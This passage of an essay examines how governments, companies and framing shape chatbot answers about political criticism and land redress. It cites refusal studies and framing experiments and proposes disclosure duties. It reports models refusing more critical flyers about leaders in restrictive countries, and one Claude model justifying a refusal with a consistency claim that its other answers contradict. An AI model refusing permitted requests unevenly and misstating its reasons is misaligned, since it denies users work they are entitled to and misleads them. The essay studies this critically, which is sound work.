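Governments can also influence models without instructing them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of political criticism, tested ten models, including one of Meta's. The board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds. The Associated Press reported on the study in July 2026, in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

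The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Türkiye) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In March 2026 they sent each model seven requests about four leaders or institutions in each place, and repeated every request five times. That makes

10 × 7 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 14,000

requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. All were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the users were not subject to the restrictive laws.

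Two of the seven requests in *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Models refused 14% of these when the target was in a permissive place, 34% when it was in a restrictive one, and 45% when it was in China. One Claude model wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused a flyer about Türkiye's president, its explanation was that it applied the same rule to every political figure "regardless of country", but its responses to the other flyer requests contradict this.

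The cause is unknown. Models may have learned from text that censors had already filtered, or companies may have trained them to be cautious. Restrictive laws do not fully explain the difference, since Taiwan, where criticism is legal, had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The difference also appeared only in requests for critical material. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. The size of the effect is uncertain because the data cover only ten places. The Oversight Board's figures for some individual models also conflict with one another, so the totals are more reliable.

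None of the requests concerned redress, but many people who claim redress are criticising a government. Some descendants of Armenians want Türkiye to return property that the Ottoman state confiscated during and after 1915. Turkish prosecutors have charged writers with insulting the nation for discussing the killings of that period. If models are reluctant to criticise Türkiye's government, an Armenian in Australia might have more trouble getting help with a flyer than a Jamaican seeking reparations from Britain, but nobody has tested this.

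The ABC News report also describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, which found that American models can absorb a government's influence from non-English training text. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that people do not generally consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. A government that controls what its newspapers print about a land seizure may therefore affect chatbots' later answers about the seizure without contacting an AI company.

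### How accurate history can change opinions

Framing can influence readers even when every sentence is true. Here are two short answers to a question about land in South Africa:

The Natives Land Act of 1913 and a later act left Africans with about 13% of South Africa's land. Between 1960 and 1983 the state forced about 3.5 million people to move. After apartheid, families lodged more than 63,000 land claims by the deadline, and thousands are still outstanding.

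South Africa has run a restitution programme since 1995, and about 2.4 million people have benefited. The state has restored about 3.9 million hectares and paid claimants R27.6 billion in compensation. The constitution also protects owners from arbitrary loss of their property.

The first answer starts with the dispossession and ends with unfinished work, while the second starts with the remedy and ends with the owners. If someone then asks readers whether the state should do more, readers of the first answer will be thinking of the losses and readers of the second will be thinking of the spending. Both answers would pass a fact-check, and they might also pass a test that only compares the help given to opposing users.

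Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They recruited 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that demanded more representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or one of three summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One summary used the model's default framing, one was deliberately liberal, and one was deliberately conservative. All were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

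| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summary moved opinion in the same direction as the deliberately liberal one, but about half as far. The conservative summary moved opinion in the opposite direction, about as far as the default did.

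The effect is small. A difference of 0.10 is the same as if one reader in ten had moved a full point and the other nine had not moved. The standardised difference was 0.14. If opinions follow a bell curve, this means a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The result is also somewhat uncertain. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary made no reliable difference in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. GPT-4o's text left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but this does not mean that Wikipedia is neutral.

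The researchers deliberately chose little-known events. Karell said that famous events would probably have produced no effect because people already have firm opinions about them (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). A South African whose family has lodged a land claim is therefore unlikely to change sides after reading one summary. A foreigner who has never heard of the Natives Land Act might be easier to influence, and foreign opinion mattered in 2025, when the US government was deciding on aid and refugees.

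Karell also suggests that small effects could add up over many conversations. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it measured opinions only once, immediately after people read the summaries. People also read other sources, and a tenth summary with the same lean may have little effect after the first nine. However, the lean extended beyond two events. GPT-4o tended to write liberal summaries of a wide range of similar ones, including anti-Black race riots, which often come up in arguments for reparations.

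### Who should decide

Every answer about land has to begin somewhere, and the company that trains the model usually chooses where. It can defend this choice as editorial freedom, as a newspaper would. But unlike newspaper readers, who can compare copies, chatbot users seldom see each other's answers. They also can't easily switch to an alternative if most of the apps they use run on the same few models. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell contrasting Wikipedia, where anyone can see how an entry was edited, with the opaque development of chatbots.

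An elected government has a mandate that a company lacks, but it is often the defendant in disputes over redress. The Crown broke the Treaty of Waitangi, the United States took the Black Hills, and South Africa's land department is responsible for the backlog of claims. A government that set the framing for everyone would be shaping how people judge its own conduct. It has a much better case for controlling the chatbot on its own land claims website, where users expect the official position and can look elsewhere for criticism of it.

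Governments can also influence the models used by people who can't vote for them. A company that changes its model to win American contracts may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. The OMB memo lets US agencies ask about changes made for foreign regulators, but it doesn't require companies to tell users in other countries, such as South Africa, about changes made for the US government.

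Operators have a good claim to set a model's framing when their purpose is obvious. A farmers' union chatbot that argues for compensating owners would not mislead anyone, and neither would a claimants' association chatbot that argues for returning land. But a bank or school that quietly told its general assistant to argue for either side would abuse its users' trust.

Users have the strongest claim to control the framing of what they themselves read. Someone who asks for the best argument for reparations should get it. But people can only choose between framings they know about, and a user who asks a plain question about history has not agreed to a slanted answer. A user's consent doesn't cover other people who later read the text.

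Affected communities know things that companies and governments may not, especially where the evidence is oral testimony. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the recordings so that outsiders could not use them freely. A community has good grounds for deciding how a model uses its recordings and which name the model uses for it, but that does not give it the right to decide how the model describes its opponents' case. Groups within a community also disagree, as Dalit organisations did over dividing the Scheduled Caste quota, so a company that consults only one organisation may take sides in an internal dispute.

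The most defensible approach is to divide responsibility for a model's framing. The model should take the history from records and the law from statutes, whoever runs it. Communities should have the most say over their own names and testimony, and users and openly partisan operators should be free to ask for advocacy. The company would then set the default framing, and because most people will read that version, it should give the fullest account of its choices.

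### What they would have to disclose

| Who sets the framing | What they should disclose | What users might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Its written principles, system prompts, dated changes, test results for each country, and requests from governments | How training text and human ratings shaped the default |
| Government | The rule or request, the answers it affects, and any claim in which the government is a party | Informal pressure on the company |
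| Operator | Its name, its viewpoint and who pays for the service | Whether the underlying model already leans or refuses |
| User | Nothing for private use, but a published text should not pass for a neutral summary | How earlier messages influenced the answer |
| Affected community | Who took part, how organisers chose them, what they have at stake and who disagreed | The views of members who did not take part |

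Some of these duties resemble existing proposals. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish their responses to government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, naming the country and the restriction. In its localization policy, OpenAI already promises a notice of that kind when a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out. Neither measure would have helped on 14 May 2025, because the change came from inside the company.

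Publishing the system prompt would have exposed that change, but it wouldn't expose changes made inside the model itself. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Platformer, the company did this by finding and amplifying the parts of the model that represent the bridge, not by writing an instruction. Someone could in principle do the same with "land grab" or "stolen land", and a reader of the published prompt would find nothing unusual. Outsiders therefore need to test the model's answers as well as read its instructions.

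An inexpensive way to do this would be to ask each major model three versions of the sample question every week, one naming South Africa, one naming New Zealand and one naming no country, and publish the answers beside the company's list of changes. If South Africa's president brings the Expropriation Act into force, the answers about South Africa should change, and the company should list the new law as the reason. If the answers change in a week when the law has not, the company should have to explain why.
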